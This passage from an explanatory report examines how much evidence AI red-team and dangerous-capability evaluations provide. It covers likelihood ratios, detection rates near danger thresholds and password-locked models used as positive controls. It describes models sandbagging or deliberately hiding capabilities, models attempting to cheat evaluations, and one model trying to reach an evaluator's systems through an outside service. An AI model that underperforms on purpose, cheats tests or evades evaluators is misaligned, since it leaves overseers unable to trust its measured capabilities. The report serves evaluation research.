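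All these guarantees assume that the evaluator chose the stopping rule in advance. Testers often look at 10 to 50 cases and decide as they go which case to try next and when to stop. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out that this violates the assumptions behind classical tests. A Bayesian calculation is less sensitive to the decision to stop, because ten straight failures have probability (1 − q)^10 whether the testers planned on ten or got discouraged and stopped there. The choice of cases still matters, because dropping a promising line of attack lowers q for the remaining attempts.

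### When the behaviour is rare

So far the alternative to a capable model has been one that never succeeds. Evaluators of harmful behaviour often want to know something else, namely whether a model does harm at an unacceptable rate or at a lower, tolerable one. Bandana Kaur, of a research group at the security company APIsec, works through this case in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint of July 2026. If p_u is the unacceptable rate and p_s the acceptable one, a run of n independent prompts with no harmful output has the likelihood ratio:

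[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The ratio of 0.77 given earlier for 520 clean trials, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, comes from this formula. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would get through all 520 prompts without a harmful output 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would do so 77% of the time. The ratio is 59% divided by 77%. A clean run is weak evidence that a model has the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would often produce one too, and a model with the lower rate would sometimes fail to.

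The ratio depends heavily on how common the harm is. These are the numbers of prompts that Kaur calculates for a clean run to shift the odds by a given factor, when the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one:

| Unacceptable harm rate | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
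| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

At a harm rate of 1%, a clean run on AdvBench divides the odds by more than ten, so Kaur rejects the view that such benchmarks are nearly worthless. She proves in two theorems that, for any limit on the number of prompts and any desired shift in the odds, there is a minimum harm rate above which some benchmark within that limit can produce the shift and below which none can. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run can halve the odds only if the unacceptable harm rate is at least about one in 72,000.

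A stricter definition of harm that includes borderline answers can reduce the number of attempts needed to rule harm out, because it counts more answers as harmful and more frequent events are easier to rule out. Making the prompts more diverse does not help if the harm rate stays the same.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains exactly one harmful output. At a harm rate of 1% and 520 prompts, the clean run provides evidence 1.4 times as strong. Both results favour the safer model here. The worse model should have produced about five harmful outputs and the safer one between two and three, so seeing only one is reassuring. Only at rates between roughly 0.13% and 0.27% does a single harmful output count against the model while a clean run still outweighs it.

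The theorems assume that evaluators count harmful outputs in independent trials. Kaur says the boundary would be overturned if adaptive elicitation were shown to need fewer trials, as harm becomes rarer, than her formula implies. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, may offer a way to show this. A rollout is one run of the model. Pernice and Aranguri blend the real model's output probabilities, in varying proportions, with those of a variant that has had less safety training and often behaves harmfully. They measure the rate of harmful behaviour at blends where it is frequent and extrapolate the trend to the real model. A thirtyfold reduction would cut Kaur's 460,514 prompts to about 15,000.

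A fixed thirtyfold reduction in attempts would let testers detect rarer harms without changing how the number of attempts needed grows as harm gets rarer, so it would not by itself meet her condition. The estimate also depends on the trend continuing beyond the blends the researchers measured. The method suits behaviour that safety training suppresses. If a model rarely completes an attack because the attack is too hard, a variant with less safety training may fail just as often.

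### Whether failures can bear on "any elicitation procedure"

Kaur makes a much more pessimistic claim about capability. She argues that if the question is whether a model could produce a harmful output "under any elicitation procedure", a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is". Her reason is that when success is rare, a capable model would be nearly as likely to fail as an incapable one. Even a million failures should then leave the prior about where it was.

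Her own general formula contradicts this. She replaces the harm rates with two elicitation rates: q₁, the probability that a procedure elicits the harm if the model has the elevated risk, and q₀, the probability that it does so if the model does not. The likelihood ratio of n independent failures is then:

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

For a single run of the procedure, q₁ is its sensitivity and q₀ its false-positive rate, so the ratio is the familiar (1 − s)/(1 − f). If no procedure can make the model produce the output, q₀ is zero apart from scoring errors, and the ratio reduces to (1 − q₁)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows for any fixed q₁ above zero. With q₁ at 0.1%, it is 0.59 after 520 failures and 0.01 after about 4,600. The 520-prompt run is therefore stronger evidence against capability than against the elevated harm rate, where its ratio was 0.77, because an incapable model is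 certain to produce a clean run, while a model with a lower harm rate could still produce a harmful output.

The claim is partly right. Failures can never rule out that an untried prompt would work, and even a procedure that the evaluators did try could elicit a capability so rarely that failures would be almost no evidence that the model lacks it. For example, if q₁ is one in a million, a thousand failures have a ratio of 0.999.

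A reader who doesn't know whether the tested procedure could ever work can average over the possibilities instead of assuming the worst. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the procedure would elicit the capability in 1% of attempts on a model that has it, and a 60% chance that it never would. Then 520 failures have a likelihood ratio of about 0.60. They lower a 50% prior to 38%, and repeating the procedure would barely lower it further.

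The general formula also shows how much more evidence a better procedure provides. Kaur's example is a red-teaming campaign, a sustained effort to break a model, that would succeed against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds by nine and lowers a 50% prior to 10%. She expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. Her passive benchmark, at harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same amount of evidence.

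A high success rate against dangerous models does not by itself make a failure strong evidence. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, one failure would divide the odds by only 1.5, and five failures together would be weaker evidence than one failure of the more discriminating campaign. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. Estimating q₁ for a real procedure requires a positive control.

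### What counts as one attempt

Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if the expert sends the model a hundred messages. The messages aren't independent attempts because the expert adjusts each one based on the last reply. If the expert misunderstands why the model is failing, that misunderstanding affects every later message. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information carried over. She thinks counting each message as a trial is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse her framework in their own favour.

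Mistakenly treating the hundred messages as independent attempts with a 5% success rate each would give a sensitivity of 99.4%, and a failed campaign would then lower a 50% prior to below 1%. If campaigns like this one actually expose a capable model 60% of the time, a failed campaign lowers that prior only to 29%.

An expert who sends a hundred messages and learns from each failure may be far more likely to succeed than one who sends a hundred fixed prompts. In principle, one could calculate the probability that the whole adaptive campaign fails by multiplying together the probability that each message fails given that all the earlier ones did. But nobody is likely to know those hundred probabilities, and it is easier to estimate the success rate of whole campaigns.

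The same reasoning applies to AI agents. In AISI's network simulations, a model issues many commands in a single run, and the whole run counts as one attempt. For chatbots, an attempt can be a prompt or a response, and the two give different rates. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. These figures can be used to estimate the share of prompts that can elicit a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is the relevant rate for someone who receives just one response.

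### When the success rate varies

When q is uncertain, putting its average into the formula for s overstates the sensitivity. Suppose a capable model's success rate on the test is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, an average of 10%. It would fail all of ten attempts 90% of the time at the 1% rate and 12% of the time at the 19% rate, which averages to 51%. At a constant rate of 10%, it would fail all ten only 35% of the time. Ten failures should therefore lower a 50% prior to 34%, rather than the 26% calculated from the average rate.

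More attempts widen the gap. At the constant rate, a capable model would have less than a 0.01% chance of failing a hundred times in a row. With the mixed rates, the chance is still 18%, almost all of it from the possibility that the rate is 1%. Early failures quickly make the higher rate unlikely, but each later failure is only weak evidence against a capability with a 1% success rate. After ten failures by a capable model, the probability that its rate is 1% has risen from 50% to 88%, and the chance of success on the eleventh attempt has dropped from 10% to about 3%.

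The loss arises only if all the attempts share the same unknown success rate, as they do when the evaluator repeats one task with one prompt. If each attempt uses a new, randomly chosen task, and the rate is 1% on half of the tasks and 19% on the other half, then each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the probability of ten failures is again 35%. Pernice and Aranguri make a related distinction between variation among prompts in a dataset and variation among a model's outputs in a single scenario. An evaluator who can make ten attempts to elicit a broad capability will usually learn more from ten different tasks or prompts than from repeating one ten times. Repetition makes sense when the claim is about that one task.

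Benchmarks often fall between these extremes because many of their prompts come from a few templates, and a model that resists one version of a template tends to resist the others. Survey statisticians correct for this dependence by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. In one of Kaur's examples, clusters of 25 prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective number of prompts by 71%. The correction is approximate. In the example with rates of 1% and 19%, the correlation between attempts is 0.09, so ten attempts count as about 5.5 independent ones. This gives a 56% chance that all ten fail, but the true figure is 51%. Kaur prefers to model the variation in the rate directly when clustering is substantial.

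Spreading attempts over many tasks helps only if those tasks resemble the ones that matter. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, examines when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. It finds that the number of tests needed for a guarantee across several environments depends on a measure of how much the environments differ. Kaur gives the extreme case of a model that does harm only in situations that test prompts almost never reach but users reach constantly. Such a model can pass any number of test prompts and still do harm nearly every time someone uses it.

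## Why models just past the danger threshold are easiest to miss

A model can exceed a danger threshold by a little or by a lot. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a threshold that a model reaches if 10% of its attempts produce code that can spread through a network and cause damage. In a test of ten attempts, a model exactly at that threshold would often fail every time, but a model that succeeds half the time would do so only about once in a thousand tests. Both models have the dangerous capability, so the test's sensitivity varies with how capable the model is.

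The first Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the simulated corporate network, and AISI later found that a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10. AISI had given some earlier models only five attempts at the full token budget. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, all five attempts would have failed 17% of the time for the first checkpoint and 1% for the newer one.

### Levels of danger and rates of detection

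In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) replace the yes-or-no capability with a level of danger, y. They assume that evaluators can order their tests by the severity of the danger they detect. At time t the model has a true level y_t, which the evaluators can't observe. It fails every test above that level and may or may not pass the tests below it. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which the model passes a test. For example, a model at level 7 that passes only the tests at levels 2, 4 and 5.5 gets an estimate of 5.5.

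If the danger threshold is y*, evaluators detect a crossing only when the model passes a test at y* or above. Only tests between y* and the model's actual capability, y_t, can reveal the crossing. A model far past the threshold has many chances to pass one of these tests, while a model just past it has very few.

The detection rate, r(y), describes how good the tests are at each level. Tests that cover a narrow band of levels, of width d around level u, detect a model above that band with probability of about r(u) × d, so they miss it with probability 1 − r(u) × d. If failing one test gives no information about the others, the probability of failing all the tests between y* and y_t is the product of these terms. As the bands get narrower, the product becomes:

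P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

If the detection rate is a constant k and the model is x levels past the threshold, the probability of a miss is exp(−kx) and the sensitivity is 1 − exp(−kx). At the threshold, x is zero, so the sensitivity is zero however good the tests are.

### What happens when the hardest tests are missing

Bova and colleagues illustrate the model with levels from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and AI systems that advance by one level per time step. They compare strong tests with weak ones that have a quarter of the detection rate. On average, evaluators detect that AI systems have crossed the threshold 0.5 time steps late with strong tests and 1.5 steps late with weak ones. With weak tests, there is also a chance of just under 10% that evaluators still haven't detected the crossing when AI systems reach level 10.

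Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results, and the table uses them to show the sensitivity for models at different distances past the threshold. The last column is for weak tests whose detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests.

| Levels past the threshold | Strong tests | Weak tests | Weak tests, few above level 6 |
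|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 86% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 98% | 63% | 45% |
| 5 | over 99% | 92% | 59% |

Bova and colleagues simulate this drop too. Evaluators miss the crossing altogether about 10% of the time with strong tests below level 6 and about 40% of the time with weak ones. Yet the average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 with weak tests, because it includes only the crossings that evaluators detect, and with few tests above level 6, most of those are detected early. A short average lag is therefore reassuring only if the chance of a complete miss is also low.

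Results are even worse if the threshold lies above the point where testing drops off. The chance of a complete miss then exceeds 80% in both scenarios, because the good tests are all below the threshold and can't show that a model has crossed it.

When Bova and colleagues swap the rates to concentrate on the most severe dangers, so that testing is poor up to level 6 and good above it, evaluators usually detect the crossing eventually, but about one time step later than with good tests throughout. They also get little warning, because at a detection rate of 0.1, a model at level 5 would have an average estimated level of only about 1. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between severe dangers and those close to the current estimate. If the aim is only to detect a crossing, tests just above the threshold are the most valuable, because they apply to every model past it.

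AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks has a gap of this kind. Only six of its tasks take human experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight token budget. These tasks could not, on their own, show whether a model had crossed a threshold set at week-long attacks, because r(y) is zero at that level. Harder suites exist, including one with 226 challenges grouped by predicted difficulty. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Many harder challenges remain, but evaluators still need to know which of them are past the danger threshold.

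### From a missed crossing to a posterior

Bova and colleagues do not calculate the probability that a model is past the threshold after a null result. Their formula can be extended to do so, with an added assumption about how far past the threshold capable models tend to be. Suppose that the excess follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so that small excesses are more common than large ones, and that the detection rate is a constant k. Averaging the miss probability exp(−kx) over that distribution gives 1/(1 + km), so:

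average sensitivity = km / (1 + km)

With a detection rate of 1 and a prior of 30%, a null result has these effects:

| Mean excess before the test (m) | Average sensitivity | Posterior | Mean excess if the model is capable after all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 22% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 18% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 67% | 12.5% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 83% | 7% | 0.83 |

Every row uses the same tests and prior. The posterior after the failure is more than three times as high in the first row as in the last only because capable models in the first row tend to be closer to the threshold.

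An evaluator who measures sensitivity on a much stronger model can therefore be badly overconfident that a new model lacks the capability. At a detection rate of 1, the tests would detect a model five levels past the threshold 99.3% of the time. If the evaluator applied that figure to a new model, a failed elicitation would lower the 30% prior to 0.3%. But if the new model, assuming it has the capability, would probably be only slightly past the threshold, with a mean excess of 0.5 levels, the correct posterior is 22%. Positive controls are therefore most useful when they are only slightly more capable than the threshold requires.

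The last column shows that a null result also lowers how dangerous a capable model is likely to be. If the mean excess is 2 levels before the test, a capable model that the tests miss is on average only 0.67 levels past the threshold, because the tests would probably have detected a much stronger one. This makes a second evaluation less informative. If the evaluators build a new, independent set of tests of the same quality, its average sensitivity is 40%, compared with 67% for the first set, and a second null result lowers the posterior from 12.5% to 8%.

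How far a model is past the threshold, m, depends largely on how much models improve between evaluations, which capability trends can help estimate. If each new model is a quarter of a level better than the last, the first one past the threshold exceeds it by at most a quarter of a level. At a detection rate of 1, the tests would detect it only about 12% of the time on average. Missing this model is less serious than missing a stronger one, because it is barely past the threshold and the developer will soon test a more capable model. But when a developer tests every small improvement, the first null result near the threshold is not strong evidence that the model is below it.

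### Setting the alarm below the threshold

Evaluators can compensate for low sensitivity near the threshold by flagging models earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan for an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may reach a critical level before the next evaluations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they leave a safety buffer, measured in months or in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods).

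A buffer also makes a null result more informative. Suppose the alarm level is two levels below the danger threshold and the detection rate is 1 throughout. A model past the threshold must also fail all the tests in the buffer to be missed, which multiplies its chance of being missed by exp(−2), or 0.14. With a mean excess of 0.5, the average miss rate drops from 67% to 9%. Some models below the danger threshold will also set off the alarm. Even if 30% of them do, a null result lowers the 30% prior to 5%, compared with 22% without the buffer.

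The buffer works only if evaluators have good tests between the alarm level and the threshold, and if a model that can do the dangerous task can usually do the easier ones. The second condition may not hold if danger has more than one dimension.

### Whether danger has a single scale

Results on general benchmarks partly support the assumption of a single scale. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 configurations of frontier models, each scored on the same twelve benchmarks, and found that a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. But with linear methods, which fitted best, three dimensions predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one did. With methods based on decision trees, one dimension predicted better than three.

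*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also rates each model with a single number and finds that this number predicts benchmark scores well. It acknowledges that one model can be better at coding and another at understanding images. These results concern general ability, but a dangerous task may depend on an unusual combination of skills.

Even hacking ability can be ranked only approximately on a single scale. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or long-term planning.

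If there are several routes to the same harm, tests of one route can miss a model that is far past the threshold on another, and making those tests harder would not solve this. Suppose capable models are equally likely to be dangerous by either of two routes and the evaluators test only one. With a detection rate of 1 and a mean excess of 2, the average sensitivity falls from 67% to 33%, and the posterior rises from 12.5% to 22%.

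### Gradual success and correlated tests

As tasks get harder, a model's chance of success falls gradually rather than dropping to zero at some level of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used statistical models with this gradual decline to reanalyse METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. A model slightly below a danger threshold can therefore pass some tests harder than the threshold, and a model slightly past it can fail many easier ones.

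Distance past the threshold is also hard to measure. METR uses the time a task takes a human, but Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A sensitivity measured on a model with ten times the required time horizon could therefore be nearly right for one threshold and far too high for another.

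*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) replaces the sharp cut-off with success curves based on METR's data. Longer tasks cost more to run, so Bova assumes evaluators on a tight budget drop the hardest ones first. If they score the model by adding up its successes, with more weight on harder tasks, they detect the crossing late or never. If they instead fit a curve to its successes and failures and extrapolate to harder tasks, the delay disappears.

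That result is encouraging but depends on the shape of the curve. The simulated successes come from the same kind of curve that the evaluators fit, so the extrapolation may be less accurate in practice. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply the newest models' reliability declines as tasks get longer.

The formula for a miss also assumes that failing one test gives no information about the next. Nguyen and Fithian allow related tasks to share unexpected difficulty and repeated runs of one system on one task to be correlated. As with repeated attempts, clustered failures make a miss more likely. At a constant detection rate of 1, a model two levels past the threshold escapes detection 14% of the time. If the rate for the whole set of tests is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9, the average is still 1, but the model escapes detection 42% of the time.

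Sandbagging could reverse this pattern, because sensitivity rises with capability only when models try to do well. Bova and colleagues note that more capable systems may have reasons to underperform and may be better at it. If a model far past the threshold can recognise the evaluation and deliberately fail all of it, it may be harder to detect than one that has just crossed.

### False passes

Because the estimate is the highest level that a model passes, one false pass can raise it a lot. This is a practical concern because models try to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found cheating attempts, whether or not they succeeded, in between 7.8% of runs (Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). In one case AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into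 AISI's evaluation systems.

Suppose there are 20 tests above the threshold, each with a 1% chance of an undetected false pass. An incapable model then has an 18% chance of appearing to have crossed the threshold. With a 30% prior, a detection rate of 1 and a mean excess of 0.5, a model that appears to have crossed has only a 52% chance of really being past the threshold. Without false passes, that chance would be 100%.

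A null result is as informative as before if false passes are equally likely for capable and incapable models. Both kinds of model avoid a false pass 82% of the time, so the 82% cancels out of the likelihood ratio and the posterior is still 22%.

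## Experiments on models with deliberately hidden capabilities

An evaluator can measure a test's sensitivity only on positive controls, which are models known to have the capability. When a model of unknown ability fails, the evaluator cannot tell whether the test missed a capability or was right. A model that passes without special effort is a weak control, because it shows only that the test detects capabilities that are easy to elicit. Better controls have a capability that prompting fails to show, but Greenblatt and colleagues note that researchers know of only a few natural examples.

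Password-locked models are built as positive controls. They imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt includes a password. Testers use the password to measure what the model can do, then try to get the same performance without it, using the elicitation method being tested. Experiments like these could provide measured elicitation rates to replace the ones Kaur had to assume.

Researchers usually report the share of the hidden performance that a method recovers:

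recovery = (accuracy after elicitation − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with password − locked accuracy)

A method can recover most of the gap between a model's locked and unlocked performance and still miss the capability, so the share it recovers is not its sensitivity. Suppose a locked model scores 10% without the password and 60% with it, and the capability claim is that the model can score at least 50%. A method that recovers 70% of the gap raises the score to 45%, a false negative, while one that recovers 90% raises it to 55% and detects the capability.

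The password lock also has to work. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats performance with the password as the ceiling for every elicitation method. It reports that a short training run failed to lock its model, which behaved like an average of the locked and unlocked versions. An elicitation method tested on such a model would look more effective than it is.

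### What fine-tuning recovers

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic benchmark, and explaining the bugs in a program. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password.

On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, needed a few hundred. The researchers suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

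On the code critiques, fine-tuning the locked model on reference critiques left its accuracy well below the ceiling, no matter how many the researchers used. They had trained the strong version with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, and it had become better at critiques than a model trained on the reference critiques. When they fine-tuned the locked model on the strong version's critiques instead, its accuracy came very close to the ceiling. The earlier elicitation had failed because the reference critiques were inadequate demonstrations, but an evaluator without access to the strong version could not have known this.

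Training on demonstrations from a weaker model left a similar shortfall. Models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B itself but often did far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to elicit dangerous capabilities. The problem is worst for skills that no human can demonstrate, as Barnett and Thiergart warned.

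Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise a good answer, not demonstrations, but it was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques when the locked model was already right some of the time. On maths, where the locked model imitated a very weak one, it often found too few correct answers to learn from. One of the methods began each round of training with 640 attempts. A locked model that succeeds on one attempt in 1,000 has a 53% chance of producing no correct answers in a round. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), fine-tuning on demonstrations fully restored a newer, strongly locked coding model within about 100 training steps, but reinforcement learning did not.

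### Comparing elicitation methods

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could elicit hidden capabilities but steering could not, and only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

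Le and colleagues then ran their own comparison on eleven password-locked models from three families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on every model (a figure above 100% means the model ended up slightly better than it was with the password). Noise injection, which randomly changes a model's weights to try to disrupt the concealment, recovered between 0% and 3%.

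Their own version of steering, called reference-grafting, recovered between 94% and 101%. It sets a few internal signals to the values they take when the model answers honestly. The researchers obtained those values with the password, which an evaluator facing a real hidden capability would not have. Without the password, grafting recovered only about 28% of a gap in hazardous knowledge. The higher figures show where the concealment is inside the model, but they don't estimate how often an audit would succeed.

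A harder kind of lock, which adds circuit-breaking to scramble the model's internal representations when the password is missing, resisted almost every elicitation method. Neither grafting nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% of the gap, although the model's accuracy with the password was within four percentage points of the original. An evaluator who had seen fine-tuning succeed on all eleven of the other models would have been wrong to trust it on this one.

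The scoring method can also exaggerate recovery. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Grafting appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was too incoherent for a real attacker to use, and the genuine recovery was 35%.

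*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for fine-tuning on two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. Full fine-tuning brought the models to average accuracies of only 28% and 18%, and a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning brought them to 39% and 21%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%, so the models could clearly do better than the fine-tuning results suggested.

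Part of the explanation may be that the demonstrations came from MMLU, while Hofstätter and colleagues had used questions about hazardous knowledge. Accuracy also varied widely between runs. Five runs of full fine-tuning on one of the models averaged 28%, with a spread of 17 percentage points around that average. An evaluator whose only fine-tuning run fails therefore has weaker evidence that the capability is absent than one whose best run out of five fails.

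Prompting is even more erratic. Niyigaba and colleagues also instructed ordinary models to underperform and then tried to counteract the instruction. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU accuracy from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Someone who had tested the technique only on Qwen would have greatly overestimated its sensitivity on Mistral.

Noise injection has a mixed record too. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2025) used it to elicit the full performance of a 120-billion-parameter model that was underperforming without having been told to. Yet noise injection recovered almost nothing from the eleven password-locked models. An elicitation method's sensitivity depends on how the capability is hidden.

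### An audit in which the evaluators did not know the answer

In the experiments described so far, the people testing an elicitation method knew that every model was hiding something, whereas real evaluators don't know whether a model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by AISI, came closer to real conditions. A red team of researchers prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which of them were hiding capabilities.

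Two models, Cedar and Oak, had deliberately hidden capabilities. Both came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and imitated one with 8 billion. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The rules required each model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given its password.

The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, had no hidden capabilities, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was the 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that only made it look larger.

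In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It flagged Oak and all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Only its verdict on Oak was right. It mistook Yew's real lack of capability for concealment partly because its high prior had led it to expect a more capable model.

Prompting caused many of these errors. The blue team tried examples of correct answers and sixteen other system prompts, some seemingly unrelated to the tasks. One prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 8 percentage points, while the password raised it by 13. But Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did, and the blue team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from a harmless one.

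In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct demonstration of a task raised its score on that task above what it achieved with the password. The blue team correctly flagged Cedar and cleared Maple, but it dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, so it classified two of the five models correctly.

The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to train the model on a hacking demonstration. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points. Training on a single demonstration therefore restored the hidden performance of both models, but the audit had a deadline and caught only one of them in each phase. If auditors don't have time to use a method, its success on positive controls overstates the sensitivity of their audit.

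The demonstration also had to come from the right task. The blue team had fine-tuned Oak on reasoning and coding problems, but its hacking score did not improve. Cedar, which underperformed broadly, improved on most tasks after training on just one. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

Oak is the more worrying precedent for dangerous-capability tests. Evaluators often train and test on safe proxy tasks, and a model that hid only the dangerous skill might show no sign of hiding anything on those tasks.

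Taylor and colleagues found that other techniques worked less well. Training Cedar and Oak to stop refusing harmful requests did not improve either model's performance, although it had worked on some locked models in earlier research. Noise injection multiplied their scores by an average of 1.09 on tasks where they were hiding ability and 1.04 on tasks where they were not. The researchers had typically seen it double the scores of models merely instructed to underperform.

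### Recovering a capability and detecting concealment

Finding out what a model can do is easier than finding out whether it was sandbagging. Successful elicitation is enough to show a capability, but to show sandbagging, an evaluator must also rule out innocent reasons for the improvement, and harmless models often improve. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions after training on one demonstration, which helped convince the blue team that it was sandbagging.

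In the second phase, the blue team flagged one of the two models that were hiding something and two of the three that weren't, so its verdicts would make a very poor test for concealment. If those rates are taken at face value, a verdict that a model is honest would have a likelihood ratio of (1 − 1/2) / (1 − 2/3), or 1.5, and would raise a 50% probability of concealment to 60%.

One detection in two cases gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99%, which is too wide to use for calibration. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate quantitative detection metrics from ten models (including five from a practice game) and a single blue team. They recommend that developers fine-tune on the task being evaluated to remove any sandbagging, detected or not.

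A model wrongly flagged as concealing a capability may still have that capability. If the claim is about what someone who can fine-tune the model could get it to do, then performance after fine-tuning is the relevant measure, whatever the reason for the improvement. If the claim is about someone who can only write prompts, fine-tuning might teach the model something that this person could not have brought out.

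Both problems appeared in the game. One of the tests was noughts and crosses against an opponent that always played the same way, so a model could win every time by copying the moves in the demonstration. Oak also gained 35 points on the hacking challenges, much more than the 13 that its password unlocked. Evaluators who fine-tune models to catch hidden capabilities may therefore have to accept a higher false-positive rate for claims about what a model can do with prompting alone.

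### Turning the counts into sensitivities

If a method succeeds on all n positive controls, the lowest sensitivity that would produce such a record at least 5% of the time is:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the rule-of-three calculation in reverse. For two successes in two cases, the bound is the square root of 0.05, or 22%. The table gives one-sided 95% confidence bounds for the experiments above, calculated the same way. A capability counts as restored if performance returned to roughly the level with the password, and as not restored if it stayed well below what the model could evidently do.

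| Method | Hidden capability | Restored | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Code, maths, MMLU and critiques (2024) | 3 of 4 | 25% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on one demonstration | Cedar and Oak | 2 of 2 | 22% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | Eleven password-locked models | 11 of 11 | 76% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | Two password-locked Mistral models | 0 of 2 | 0% | 78% |
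| Fine-tuning | One circuit-broken model | 0 of 1 | 0% | 95% |
| Noise injection | Eleven password-locked models | 0 of 11 | 0% | 24% |
| Anti-refusal training | Cedar and Oak | 0 of 2 | 0% | 78% |

The five rows for fine-tuning total 16 successes in 20 cases, or 80%. That figure is nearly meaningless as a general sensitivity, because one research group supplied more than half of the cases. If Le and colleagues had built two locked models instead of eleven, the total would have been 7 in 11, or 64%, even though fine-tuning would work just as well.

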